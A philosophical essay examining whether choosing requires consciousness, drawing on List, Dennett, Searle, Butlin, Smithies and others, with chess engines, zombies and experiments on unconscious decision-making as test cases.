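### Does choosing depend on how hard a system is to explain?

McCarthy and List agree that a chess program assesses its moves and plays the best one. McCarthy thinks this is enough for choosing, whereas List asks whether anyone needs to describe the program as doing this. List adds that a system could count as choosing, as people do, if it were so complex that explaining it any other way became practically infeasible. This seems to make choosing depend on the abilities of whoever is explaining the system. Suppose a mathematician discovers a simple formula that gives a chess engine's move in any position.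 The engine still works exactly as before, so it would be odd if it had stopped choosing.

List has an answer to this because, unlike Dennett, he treats a good explanation as evidence of agency and not as what agency consists in. On this view, the formula would change only what people have reason to believe about the engine, just as losing a driving licence removes evidence that someone can drive but not the ability. But indirect evidence matters less when people can inspect the engine directly. Programmers know that a chess engine compares moves because they wrote the code that does it, and another description gives them no reason to doubt that it does.

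The other description also has a problem, which List partly concedes in a footnote. It has to specify which position follows which, either by using the objective function or by giving the move for every position. If it uses the objective function, List says, one might argue that it has not really eliminated choice. A complete table of moves is practical for noughts and crosses, but chess has far too many positions. One could also point to the program's code, but the code describes generating moves, scoring the results and taking the highest score.

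The engine even seems to pass List's test of causal control, because its move depends on the scores it assigns and not on the particular electrical currents in the computer. If it had given the knight move a lower score, it would have played something else. It would still have played the knight move on a different computer, where the currents were different but the scores were the same.

List is more convincing when he says that treating the chess computer as a choosing agent credits it with richer capacities than it has. Its goals and beliefs, if it has any, concern only a chessboard. But this seems a better reason to say that it chooses within narrow limits than to deny that it chooses. List himself allows that the scope for choice can be wide or narrow and that free will may come in degrees.

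### Alternatives in a deterministic system

A program's code and exact state determine what it will do next. McCarthy requires alternatives to exist only in the theory a system uses to compare its actions, but List requires that the system really could take them.

His solution is to describe the same system at two levels. At the micro-level, a self-driving car's computer performs a vast number of binary operations, and its exact state at one moment fixes the next. A macro-level description might include only the facts that the car is approaching a junction on its way to the station and that two roads lead there. Many micro-states fit this description, and some lead to one road and some to the other. Both roads are therefore possible given the macro-state, even though the car's actual micro-state allows only one. List thinks the macro-level is the right one for questions about choice, because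 that is where we explain what agents do.

On its own, this argument would also count a rolling stone as choosing. The description "A round stone is rolling towards a tree" fits many micro-states, some of which take the stone to the left and some to the right. List excludes the stone because it is not an agent, so his first condition does most to separate choosers from other things, and the openness of the macro-level does little.

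A macro-level description can also be so detailed that it leaves only one option open. If it includes the facts that the car has rated the northern road higher and always follows its ratings, only the northern road is consistent with it. List's treatment of Martin Luther suggests that an action can still be available to an agent that is certain not to take it. Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List argues that he could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Similarly, List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes, yet the choice is still up to him.

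Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, reach a similar result by asking what "could have" means. They discuss the philosopher John Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. If determinism is true and everything before the stroke were exactly the same, he would miss every time. Taylor and Dennett think he could still have holed it if he does so in some situations very similar to the actual one. If the situations were allowed to differ too much, even a hopeless golfer "could have" holed the putt, because in some of them he would have had years of lessons.

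Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, a page on a critic's website, quotes a passage in which Taylor and Dennett apply determinism to computer chess. A computer's random numbers are not truly random, so restarting it and running the same program produces the same varied series of games. If it failed to castle at some point in one of them, it will fail to castle there after every restart. But if it would have castled with a slightly different "random" number or a little more time, then by Taylor and Dennett's standard it could have castled. A program without any code for castling could not. The critic objects that a computer with a source of quantum randomness would not repeat its games. That is true, but it is hard to see why this randomness would make the computer any more of a chooser. Adlam and colleagues allow some randomness in an agent's selection, but not so much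 that the selection no longer serves the agent's goals.

Dennett argues that people in a deterministic world can avoid things, such as being hit by a baseball, and that what they avoid was avoidable, so not everything in such a world is inevitable. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, replies that those who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean everything that actually happens, and the ball did not actually hit anyone. Dennett therefore has to add that the ball could have hit someone, in the sense that it does so in similar situations. His opponents can accept this and still maintain that only one outcome was possible in exactly those circumstances.

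The weaker sense of "could" may be enough for choosing, since comparing options requires only that the system would have acted differently if it had evaluated them differently. Whether freedom requires more is a separate dispute. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, meaning they think free will is compatible with determinism.

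### Whose goals are they?

A chess engine aims at checkmate because its programmers gave checkmate the highest value. One might therefore say that only the programmers have goals, and that the engine serves those goals.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore develop this objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025). They begin with basic agency, the capacity to respond to one's surroundings in pursuit of goals. A bacterium has this capacity because it continually adjusts itself and its course to survive. They argue that current AI systems lack it because these systems optimise outcomes that people specified, within limits set by their design and training data.

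An autonomous agent must also set and revise its own goals and act on values that are genuinely its own. On this account, "genuine choice" involves selecting from an adequate range of worthwhile options in the light of values that the agent has critically examined and endorsed. In an example taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a pit can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has choices, but they are too meagre for him to direct his own life. An AI system, on the same account, can weigh options against criteria but cannot question the criteria, much like a person whose values result from an oppressive upbringing. The strongest form of the objection is that a machine gets its values from others and also has no way to make them its own.

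But people did not design their own drives either. Nobody decides to find sugar pleasant or pain unpleasant. List points out that if free will required control over everything that had shaped one's preferences, nobody would have it. In *Higher Games*, an article in MIT Technology Review, Dennett notes that Deep Blue's designers did much of its analysis for it, but that Kasparov had also inherited a great deal from other players, coaches and books. This comparison concerns knowledge of chess more than goals, but it suggests that a player can make a choice using what others have provided.

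Formosa and colleagues could reply that people can question what they inherit. Some fast, and some give up the career their parents wanted for them. A chess engine can't do this, but that is a difference in autonomy. A woman with an oppressive upbringing who compares two jobs and takes the one her parents would approve of has still chosen a job. If AI systems are like her, they choose without being autonomous. The objection would also apply to companies, since founders and shareholders set their goals.

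In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) replies instead that some machines acquire goals through learning. He contrasts two ways to train a system. In *supervised learning*, the system receives the correct answer for each input. AlexNet learned to label pictures this way, and its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a reward, and its action affects the situation it faces next. DQN learned to play Atari games this way, using the screen image and the score.

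In a game, a move may earn nothing itself but lead to a position from which the player can score. DQN estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s. Its learning rule changes this value in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the action earned, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose all values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program changes a value by half the calculated amount each time. If the second of two moves earns 10, its value rises to 5. The next time the program makes the first move, which earns nothing, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of that move rises to 2.25. The program comes to select the first move because of what it leads to. Butlin thinks learning of this kind gives a system goals, and that AlexNet has none because its learning did not depend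 on what its outputs led to.

By this standard, the thermostat is not an agent. Neither is a program that only plans with a model its programmer supplied, which rules out the searching noughts-and-crosses program and a chess engine whose programmers wrote its whole evaluation function. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, would probably pass. Butlin denies that a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour exactly is an agent. Like McCarthy, he distinguishes between systems that behave identically, but he does so by their history. He accepts the strange consequence that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged from a swamp by chance would not be an agent at first.

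DQN's designers still decided that the score would be its reward, but the program had to learn which moves were worth making to get it. People are in a similar position. Because of evolution, they find some things rewarding from the start, but they have to learn a great deal about how to get them. So Butlin's account does not show that a machine's ultimate goals are its own, but it makes it harder to dismiss everything the machine pursues as its designers' goals.

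Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that also use a model to search forward can do something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. His account concerns agency, and a system might be an agent without comparing the consequences of its options.

### Which criteria mention consciousness?

McCarthy, Dennett, List, Butlin, and Adlam and colleagues all state their criteria without mentioning consciousness, and List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. Formosa and colleagues allow that basic agency may not require consciousness, since bacteria pursue goals without conscious awareness. But they think autonomous agency requires a degree of self-consciousness, because an agent that revises its own values has to be aware of itself as a distinct agent. This requires awareness, and they would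 need a further argument to show that it also requires experience.

A company is a poor example of choice without consciousness. It may have no experience of its own, but conscious people compare its options. A chess engine is a better test because no conscious being takes part in comparing the moves during the game.

A criterion can also depend on consciousness without mentioning it. List defines desires only as representations of a state to be achieved or rankings of such states, and a chess engine's scores might meet that definition. But he notes that some philosophers think agency or having thoughts about anything requires consciousness. If they are right, no unconscious system meets his first condition.

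## Do reasons and deliberation require experience?

A chess engine plays a knight move because that move got the highest score. Someone who thinks consciousness is part of the concept of choice can accept this and still deny that the engine wants to make the move, has a reason for it, or has made up its mind. Arguments for this view start from what it takes to have a belief about a knight, what it takes to deliberate, or how a decision looks to the person making it. The best-known argument against it starts from philosophical zombies, hypothetical beings physically identical to us but without consciousness.

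### Could an unconscious system have beliefs about anything?

Beliefs and desires are about things, a property philosophers call *intentionality*. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants a mosquito to go away has a desire about the mosquito and its leaving. Words and signposts have intentionality too, but apparently only because people use them to mean something. If a storm left branches in the shape of an arrow, they would not point anywhere until somebody took them for a sign.

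The argument from content runs as follows:

1. A chooser needs states that are about its options and what they would lead to.
2. These states must be about those things in their own right, and not only because someone interprets them that way.
3. Only conscious states, and states that could become conscious, are about anything in their own right.
4. So only something capable of consciousness can choose.

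The first premise seems safe, because a system that compares actions must represent even the ones it will not take. Robots that have no central maps or plans might seem to challenge it. Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed building robots from layers of simple reflexes. In one of them, Allen, the first layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it to explore distant places. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, sees no argument that such a design could not achieve what the philosopher Robert Kirk calls the "basic package", which includes choosing between courses of action in the light of information and goals. But Allen is a poor example of choosing, because it wandered when it had nothing to avoid and never compared wandering with avoiding.

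Müller also illustrates the second premise with a "Weather Rock" that hangs outside an Australian club. A sign explains that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if it is swinging, it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather but represents it only for the people who read it that way. Müller thinks the same is true of the "plans" and "goals" in an ordinary AI program, which are plans and goals only because programmers call them that. If so, the engine's score is a preference only because we read it as one.

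But unlike the rock, the engine uses its state: it selects the knight move because of the move's score, whether or not anybody reads that score as a preference. It is not obvious why a state that guides selection without an interpreter needs to be about anything in a further sense.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a state's job does not settle what the state is about. Suppose two people take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If they write the numbers in a magic square, every winning set forms a line, so the game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. The searching program that plays noughts and crosses could play this game without any change to its code, so nothing inside the program settles whether its states are about squares or sums.

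In *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action*, Woodward includes this kind of reasoning among the arguments that the philosopher John Searle and his allies give for the third premise. They claim that every attempt to explain content without consciousness leaves that content hopelessly indeterminate. They also claim that such attempts imply that unthinking things such as tornadoes and toilets have beliefs, and that content makes no sense unless it is presented to a subject.

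A natural response is to connect the program to a real board with a camera and a mechanical arm. Its states would then respond to squares and cause changes on them, which seems a good reason to say that they are about squares. Many philosophers explain content this way, by what a state does within a system and what it responds to outside. Others add biological function, and say that a state in a frog's brain represents a fly because it helps the frog survive by catching flies. But why should the state represent flies rather than small dark moving things in general? Woodward objects that what a state responds to often differs from what it is about. He also thinks that cause and effect alone cannot make one thing be about another, however elaborate the connections.

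Searle's version of the third premise is the *connection principle*, that a state can have content of its own only if it is conscious or could be. His main reason is that a thought always presents its object in some particular way, which he calls the thought's *aspectual shape*. The woman at the chessboard wants to capture the pawn attacking her knight. That pawn also protects Black's king, but she has not noticed this, so she has no desire to capture the king's protector. Searle thinks facts about neurons or behaviour cannot account for aspectual shape.

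Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel and other philosophers have since developed a broader theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, the theory is that some experiences are about things by their very nature, and that all other states with content are importantly related to experiences. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) point out in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that philosophers had for decades widely assumed that aboutness and experience were independent of each other.

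The obvious objection to the third premise is that people have unconscious beliefs. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, calls the theory a "nonstarter" for this reason. Searle's answer for ordinary cases is that an unconscious belief is a capacity to produce a conscious thought. For example, while the woman studies the board, she also believes that her train leaves at six, and she could think about the train consciously even though she isn't doing so now.

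This answer works less well for states that nobody can bring to mind. Some linguists explain language learning by appealing to an unconscious grasp of grammatical rules, which speakers cannot report however hard they try. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, ask in what sense such a state "could" be conscious. If we only need to be able to imagine the state being conscious, the principle rules out nothing that a linguist would want to say, because we can imagine a pill that makes all the rules of grammar open to introspection.

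If Searle means that the same state could have been conscious, the principle is stronger but more doubtful. Fodor and Lepore consider words on the tip of the tongue. When people guess at such a word, they get its first letter and number of syllables right more often than they would by chance. Each word in memory might have a level of activity and come to mind only when that level passes a threshold. A state above the threshold would then have very different effects from one below it, so the two may be different states. In that case, the unconscious state could never have been conscious.

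Fodor and Lepore admit that this is a technical objection. They object more broadly that Searle never explains why consciousness should give a state its content. They suggest that nothing he has said rules out something else, such as relative humidity, doing so instead.

But they also find it plausible that a creature that could never be conscious would have no states with content. As far as anyone knows, all the unconscious states that psychologists postulate belong to creatures that are at least sometimes conscious. These states are good evidence that a particular belief can be unconscious, but not that a chess engine could have such a belief.

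In *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, Prata (2022) finds a conflict within Searle's position. Suppose a man unconsciously resents his brother as the one who got the family house, and therefore takes the seat farthest from him. If the objective facts about the man's brain don't include this way of seeing his brother, it is hard to understand how the unconscious resentment could cause his choice of seat.

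According to Woodward, most philosophers of mind reject the connection principle because everyday and scientific psychology freely use unconscious states that have no essential tie to consciousness. Searle's supporters are right that competing theories of content have serious problems, but it does not follow that consciousness solves them. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that a chooser must be capable of consciousness. That would rule out choice by a chess engine that could never be conscious, but an ordinary person could still make a choice without being conscious of anything about it.

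### What would deliberation lack without consciousness?

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (Himma, 2009) is about moral agents, those we can hold accountable for what they do. Himma thinks that dogs are agents because they perform acts, but that only people are rational agents because only people can deliberate on reasons. Moral agents must be able to choose their acts freely and know right from wrong. They need moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to see when a principle applies, such as recognising that firing a gun at a person's head falls under the rule against harming people. Himma thinks that every one of these conditions presupposes consciousness, although none refers to it explicitly.

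Applied to choice in general, his view suggests this argument:

1. Choosing requires deliberating about reasons.
2. Deliberating about reasons requires understanding them.
3. Understanding requires consciousness.
4. So choosing requires consciousness.

Asma (2022), in *The relationship between free will and consciousness*, gives examples that count against the first premise. Someone who stops at a red light acts for a reason without weighing anything. A chess master may see the right move at once. If a woman decides one day to cycle to work instead of taking the metro, and by the fifth ride no longer deliberates about it, it would be odd to say that only the first ride was up to her.

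Conscious deliberation also does not guarantee that what follows is the agent's own doing. Asma cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber forms an intention to let go to be rid of the weight, and the thought unnerves him so much that he accidentally loses his grip. His intention caused the fall, and he may have deliberated at length before forming it, but he did not let go intentionally.

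Himma's defenders could limit the argument to choices that people do deliberate about. The question is then whether understanding reasons requires consciousness. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment may seem to support them. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with rules for responding to Chinese characters. By following the rules, the man sends out sensible replies to questions he cannot read. Searle concludes that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding, so a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. The usual reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

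Whether or not the whole system understands the questions, the man in the room is conscious and still does not understand them. So the example does not show that a computer fails to understand because it lacks consciousness. To show that, Searle would have to add that understanding requires states with content of their own and that such content requires consciousness, which brings back the connection principle.

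Deliberation may also include a step that an unconscious system could not perform. The philosopher Marc Slors, whose view Asma discusses, gives the example of planning a flight. A traveller has to combine her preferences, the time she needs to arrive and the airline's schedule. Slors thinks she needs conscious reflection to do this, and that she would not have formed the resulting intention without it.

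A booking program also combines a schedule with a list of preferences, but it considers only what its designers provided for. Halfway through planning, the traveller may remember that her sister is ill and wonder whether she should go at all. Almost anything she knows could be relevant. Many researchers think that consciousness makes this possible by bringing together information from separate parts of the mind. This would explain why a person can deliberate in ways the program can't. But the program lacks awareness, meaning information that is widely available for reasoning and control. As Woodward says, integrating information and having experiences are different concepts, so one might occur without the other.

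The psychologist Roy Baumeister presents evidence that people need consciousness to understand certain sequences of thought, including those about logical and causal relations, and that they choose freely by rehearsing stories about what they might do. Woodward replies that consciousness may have acquired such tasks by an accident of evolution. The evidence may show how people deliberate, but an argument that deliberation requires consciousness must also show that no agent could deliberate without it.

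Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, suggest what this accident might have been. They model reasoning as a search through a tree of future situations, in each of which the reasoner considers what it would perceive and decide. In animals, the circuits that process vision also take part in imagining, and some of them trigger automatic reactions. An animal that imagined meeting a predator might therefore panic as if the predator had arrived. To plan safely, it has to keep track of what is happening now and what it is only imagining. Sritriratanarak and Garcia call this ability "experiential awareness" and argue that designers could build machines that lack such automatic reactions and so don't need it.

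Their conclusion goes a little too far, because a machine also needs to keep track of what is real. A chess program that mixed up an imagined position with the one on the board would soon make an illegal move. It avoids this by storing the actual position at the start of its search tree. This may or may not count as a very simple form of experiential awareness as they define it. Either way, their definition concerns what a system can tell apart, and they take no position on whether such awareness involves experience.

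Himma could say that understanding a reason includes feeling its force, and that no list of operations captures this. He would then need to explain what the feeling contributes to deliberation, since it might only accompany the process. He remarks that praise and punishment make sense only for beings who can feel pride or shame, but that concerns accountability, and a being that could feel neither might still work out which of two flights to take.

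### Does a chooser need a point of view?

A person trying to decide what to do does not usually predict what she will do from her own desires. Someone who notices that she wants to shout at a colleague can ask whether she has any good reason to. Once she has asked, the strength of the desire does not answer her question. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard puts this ability to step back from an inclination at the centre of her account of action. It suggests a further argument:

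1. To choose, one must step back from one's inclinations and ask what there is reason to do.
2. This requires understanding, from one's own point of view, what one is doing and why.
3. Only something with experience has a point of view of its own.
4. So only something with experience can choose.

The first premise excludes many ordinary choices. Greedy John, who always takes the larger sum, never asks whether being richer is a reason to do anything. The shopper who takes the cheaper milk doesn't ask whether to care about money. One could reply that both could have asked, and that this is enough. If it isn't, the premise describes something more demanding than comparing options, much like Aristotle's deliberate choice. People who use "choose" to mean comparing options and picking one need not disagree with it.

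Asma defends something like the second premise. She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. A cook cutting an onion does not watch her hands to find out that she is making soup. She can say straight away why she is cutting it, and her knowledge of what she is doing helps to bring about the cutting. In Asma's view, acting for a reason consists in having such an understanding while one acts, and does not require deliberating beforehand.

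On this basis, Asma distinguishes choosing from picking by whether the options differ in a way that matters from the agent's perspective. Suppose a shop sells the same sweets in purple and green bags, and a shopper slightly prefers purple. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser would call this a choice because of the preference. Asma thinks it is a case of picking, because nothing important to the shopper depends on which bag she takes. On Asma's account, someone with no clear preference between a demanding job and a quiet one still faces a genuine choice, because the two jobs would give her different lives.

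Asma can defend the second premise against an objection from habit. Woodward observes that most drivers signal before a turn without being aware of it, although they do it for a reason, to warn other drivers. But Asma does not require a driver to think about the signal. She can say that he understands what it is for, provided that he could immediately explain it if asked.

This defense of the second premise weakens the third, because the ability to answer "Why?" is a matter of awareness. Suppose the delivery robot stores its plan as a series of goals, in which it crosses the bridge to reach the customer and reaches the customer to deliver a parcel. If someone asks why it is on the bridge, it reads the answer from the plan, without needing to observe its own wheels. The same plan sends it across the bridge. This is very close in structure to what Asma says about the cook.

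A programmer could also give the robot a way of stepping back. When the robot's plan requires it to hurry, a second procedure might check whether hurrying would damage the parcel and, if so, change the plan. The robot would then represent one of its own inclinations and decide whether to follow it. Korsgaard's defenders may object that the robot cannot question the standard it uses for the check. But a person who examines her desires also relies on standards she is not examining at that moment, so the difference may be only one of degree.

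Asma would probably not accept that this robot has a point of view. She thinks describing an agent from the outside leaves out what its actions mean to the agent, and a parcel may mean nothing to the robot. Showing that a system can represent itself does not settle the question about valuing, which is whether anything can matter to a system that feels nothing.

One way to make the link with consciousness more direct that Woodward describes is to hold that people act for a reason only if they have privileged access to it, and that only consciousness gives us such access to our own mental states. On this view, the robot would not act for reasons if reading its own plan is not the right kind of access. But some philosophers think that a state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about it. If they are right, a robot that had such thoughts about its own inclinations would be conscious,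 so it would not be an example of choice without consciousness.

The other way is to say that the self is the conscious subject. On this view, an unconscious machine has no self, so there is nobody to make a choice. This assumes most of what it is supposed to prove, because someone who believes that a robot could choose also believes that the robot would be the thing that chose. On the related question of control, Müller grants that a conscious agent, an "I" that is aware and responsible for its decisions, needs some kind of central control, but he says that we have no argument that intelligent action requires a conscious agent.

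### Would a zombie choose?

A zombie twin of the woman at the chessboard would be physically indistinguishable from her and subject to the same physical laws, but it would not be conscious. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* explains that this lack of consciousness does not directly imply any difference in how the twin moves. Under standard assumptions about physics, its eyes would move over the same squares, its brain would show the same patterns of activity, and after a minute it would move the knight to the third square. If asked why, it would say that it did not like the look of the other two.

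The argument from zombies is short:

1. We can coherently describe a being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience.
2. Such a being would compare options and act on the result.
3. Comparing options and acting on the result is choosing.
4. So the concept of choosing does not include experience.

The claim being challenged is that an unconscious chooser is a contradiction, like a widow whose husband is alive. A coherent description of an unconscious chooser would be enough to refute it, without showing that zombies could actually exist.

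Dennett denies the first premise. He thinks that people who claim to imagine a zombie have not imagined everything it would have to do. It would notice its own perceptions, remember them, compare them and report on them, and he doubts that it would then lack anything. In a 1995 article he compares the zombie to a person who has lost her health while all her bodily functions and powers remain intact. Health is not an extra ingredient that one could subtract from a body in perfect working order. *Zapping the zombies* notes a common complaint that Dennett's arguments, and similar ones by Wittgenstein and Ryle, rely too much on behaviour and too little on what happens inside the organism.

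Müller rejects zombies for a different reason. He thinks experience is one of the causes of what people do. A woman takes her hand off a hot stove partly because it hurts. If the pain helps cause the movement, one cannot remove it and leave everything else as it was. But this does not show that only pain could cause such a movement. An engineer might build a robot with a damage signal that makes it withdraw its hand, and whether the robot felt anything would still be an open question.

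If zombies are incoherent, this argument against the need for experience fails, but that does not show that choosing requires experience. On Dennett's view, anything that functioned exactly as a person does would be conscious. A chess engine functions very differently from a person, so it could be unconscious and still choose. Even if the human way of choosing brings consciousness with it, we would need another argument to show that it is the only way to choose.

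One can also accept that zombies are coherent and deny that they choose. The philosopher Declan Smithies takes up this possibility in *The mental lives of zombies* (2012). Unlike Searle, he thinks there are good empirical reasons to accept that unconscious states can represent things, so the twin's brain could represent the pawn and the knight. But he argues that cognition, including belief and reasoning, is tied to rationality, and that rationality is tied to consciousness. When the woman sees the pawn attack her knight, her experience gives her a reason to believe that the knight is in danger. The twin processes the same light in the same way, but on a view like this it has no such reason.

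For this to count against the second premise, Smithies must claim that the twin's states cannot be rational or irrational at all, so that they are not beliefs and its calculations are not reasoning. The twin would then represent the possible moves and settle on one without ever considering what it had reason to do. It is not enough that the twin has bad reasons, because people often choose for bad reasons, as when a woman picks lottery numbers from her dreams.

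In *Book Symposium*, Raleigh raises two difficulties for Smithies's later book. Smithies accepts unconscious representations because our best scientific theories refer to them, and one difficulty is whether the same reason would support attributing rationality to zombies. If psychologists studied the twin's chess, they would probably explain the knight move by saying that the twin saw the threat and compared the replies, just as they would for the woman.

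Raleigh also asks what experience could explain if a woman and her zombie twin are alike in every cause and effect. The woman is supposed to base her belief on her experience, while the twin has only something that resembles a belief. Yet the same causal process leads to the knight move in both cases. Smithies could answer that experience justifies the woman's belief even if it doesn't affect what she does, just as a perfect forgery isn't money even if it buys the same things as a genuine banknote. But a banknote is genuine because of where it came from, which investigators could in principle discover. No investigation of how the woman and her twin selected their moves would reveal that only one of them had a reason.

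Smithies has a stronger case with the twin's beliefs about itself. The twin presumably says that it is conscious, but McGinn, in *Believing Zombies*, asks what reason a zombie could have for believing this. People believe they are conscious because they are, and because this is evident to them. A zombie has no such evidence, and McGinn thinks beliefs need reasons. This is much less of a problem for a belief about a pawn, since the twin has eyes and the pawn is really there. So one might accept that the twin cannot believe it is conscious but still think it has a reason to move its knight. Jen Semler goes further in an article that MINT Lab summarises, where she argues that an agent can respond even to moral reasons without being conscious.

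### Does List answer his opponents?

List uses zombies to argue that free will does not require consciousness. A zombie could meet his three conditions of agency, alternatives and control without experiencing anything. He also thinks consciousness is not sufficient for free will, since one can imagine a passive "experience machine" that feels things but never chooses or controls anything. Consciousness and free will may in fact go together in living creatures, but List says they would be necessarily connected only if someone could show that intentional agency itself requires consciousness.

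Searle's followers and Smithies think they can show something very like this. List does not examine their arguments. He explains that he prefers to keep theories separate and to use "thin" definitions, which build in as few assumptions as possible. For example, he defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and leaves consciousness out of the definition.

But something can be necessary even if a definition leaves it out. Defining water as the clear liquid that fills rivers and that people drink does not mention hydrogen, yet nothing without hydrogen meets the definition. Similarly, Searle could accept List's definition of belief and still say that only a system capable of consciousness has any representations of its own. List does not accept this premise, but he has not refuted it.

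Thin definitions are still useful here because they don't settle the dispute in advance. If "belief" meant "conscious or potentially conscious representation", an engine with no capacity for consciousness would lack beliefs by definition. Under List's definition, Searle has to show that such an engine has no representations, and Smithies has to show that it lacks some further feature that beliefs must have.

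List's one positive reason for attributing beliefs to a system is that they explain what it does. Beliefs and desires explain the zombie's knight move as well as they explain the woman's, so by this test the evidence that the zombie has them is equally good. Searle would say that the zombie only behaves as if it had beliefs, and that we cannot tell the difference from how well the explanation works. That position is consistent, but he needs some other reason to think there is a difference, and the reason he offers is the disputed connection between content and consciousness.

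## What can people decide without awareness?

Even if the concept of choice allows for unconscious choosers, people might be unable to choose without consciousness. Experiments can test only part of this claim, because experimenters can't switch off a volunteer's consciousness and then ask her to choose. Instead, they hide one piece of information from her and see whether it still affects what she does. If it does, she has used it without being aware of it. If it doesn't, the task may require awareness, though not necessarily experience, as Block's discussion of blindsight showed.

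### Keeping information hidden

The most common way to hide information from awareness is *masking*. A symbol appears on a screen for perhaps a thirtieth of a second, with a jumbled pattern immediately before and after it, and most people report seeing only the pattern. In *continuous flash suppression*, one eye sees an image while the other sees bright, rapidly changing patterns, which can keep the image invisible for seconds at a time. In blindsight, the cause is brain damage rather than an experimental technique.

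Experimenters also have to check that people were unaware of the information. They can ask people what they saw, or make them guess between two answers and compare their scores with chance. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* calls these subjective and objective criteria and notes that researchers have not agreed on which to use. The two criteria can give opposite results, as in blindsight.

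A weak test of awareness can make a conscious effect look unconscious. Suppose a participant glimpses the hidden symbol on one trial in five and guesses between two options on the rest. She will be right on those 20% of trials and on half of the other 80%, for a score of 60%. If the experimenter asks only at the end whether she saw the symbols, she may well say no, because she usually didn't, and her score will look like evidence of unconscious knowledge. If the experimenter asks after every trial, he can exclude the trials with a glimpse, and the participant's score on the others will be about 50%.

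The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed research on unconscious influences in 2014 and concluded that, because awareness had been poorly tested, these influences had been given far too large a role in explanations of how people decide. They called for researchers to test awareness of the information that matters for the decision, at the time of the decision, using tests sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. Shanks later described a problem with testing everyone's awareness once and analysing only the people who score at chance, as researchers often do. Scores on a short test depend partly on luck, so this group will include some people who were aware but scored badly.

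### What people fail to notice

Mudrik and colleagues sorted about 60 papers by what the participants were unaware of. In most of the papers, people could perceive the factor that influenced them but were unaware of its influence. For example, shoppers choose a snack bar more often when it is in the middle of a display than at the side. People are less willing to buy a theatre ticket if they have already lost one than if they have lost the same amount in cash. More people become organ donors when donation is the default. Mudrik and colleagues offer their count as an illustration, since they did not try to cover the whole literature.

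These findings suggest that people often don't know why they chose as they did. But the shopper saw the bars and knew which one she was taking, so calling her choice unconscious would be misleading.

Studies that hide the factor itself come closer to unconscious choice. Mudrik and colleagues report substantial evidence that hidden cues can bias picking, which means making arbitrary decisions such as whether to press a left or a right button. The evidence for decisions made for reasons is more complicated, and the effects are typically small. For example, a drink's hidden brand name can make people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they are already thirsty. No study in the review showed a hidden cue overcoming a strongly held conviction.

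We would expect this difference if hidden cues have a weak effect. When a woman has no reason to prefer left or right, a weak cue can determine her choice, much as the order of a list does for a chess program with two equally good moves. When she does have reasons, the same cue will change her decision only if those reasons are nearly balanced.

Even the evidence about picking without awareness depends on how awareness was checked. In *To look or not to look*, a cue that flashed for 16 milliseconds influenced which way people looked when they were free to look either way. But they did better than chance when asked where the cue had been, so they may have been partly aware of it.

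Mudrik and colleagues list several findings that did not hold up:

- Food smells failed to influence what people chose to eat.
- Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, turned out to be much weaker than first reported.
- A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found that nudges such as defaults were less effective than the original studies had suggested.
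- Two projects, in 23 and 36 laboratories and with more than 5,000 participants between them, failed to reproduce "ego depletion", the loss of self-control after earlier effort.

In a well-known study of parole hearings, judges released more prisoners at the start of the day and after a meal break. Hunger may explain this pattern, but the order of the cases could too, because a later study found that prisoners with a lawyer went first in each session.

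### Learning from symbols nobody sees

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* that people can learn which hidden symbols are worth money and act on what they have learned. This is more impressive than a hidden cue pushing someone's hand to the left, which doesn't require much of her.

On each trial, a masked abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds, and participants chose between a safe response, which earned nothing, and a risky one, which won a pound, lost a pound or had no effect, depending on the symbol. Participants knew this and were told to follow their intuition. Someone who ignored the symbols would have earned nothing on average. The 20 participants won an average of £7.50 over three sessions of 120 trials, and by the end they responded correctly 63% of the time.

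Their awareness check was stricter than most. Participants saw two masked symbols in a row and had to say whether they were the same. They were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers later showed the symbols unmasked, no participant recognised any of them, but participants liked the winning ones better. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, followed the values and errors of a learning rule much like DQN's.

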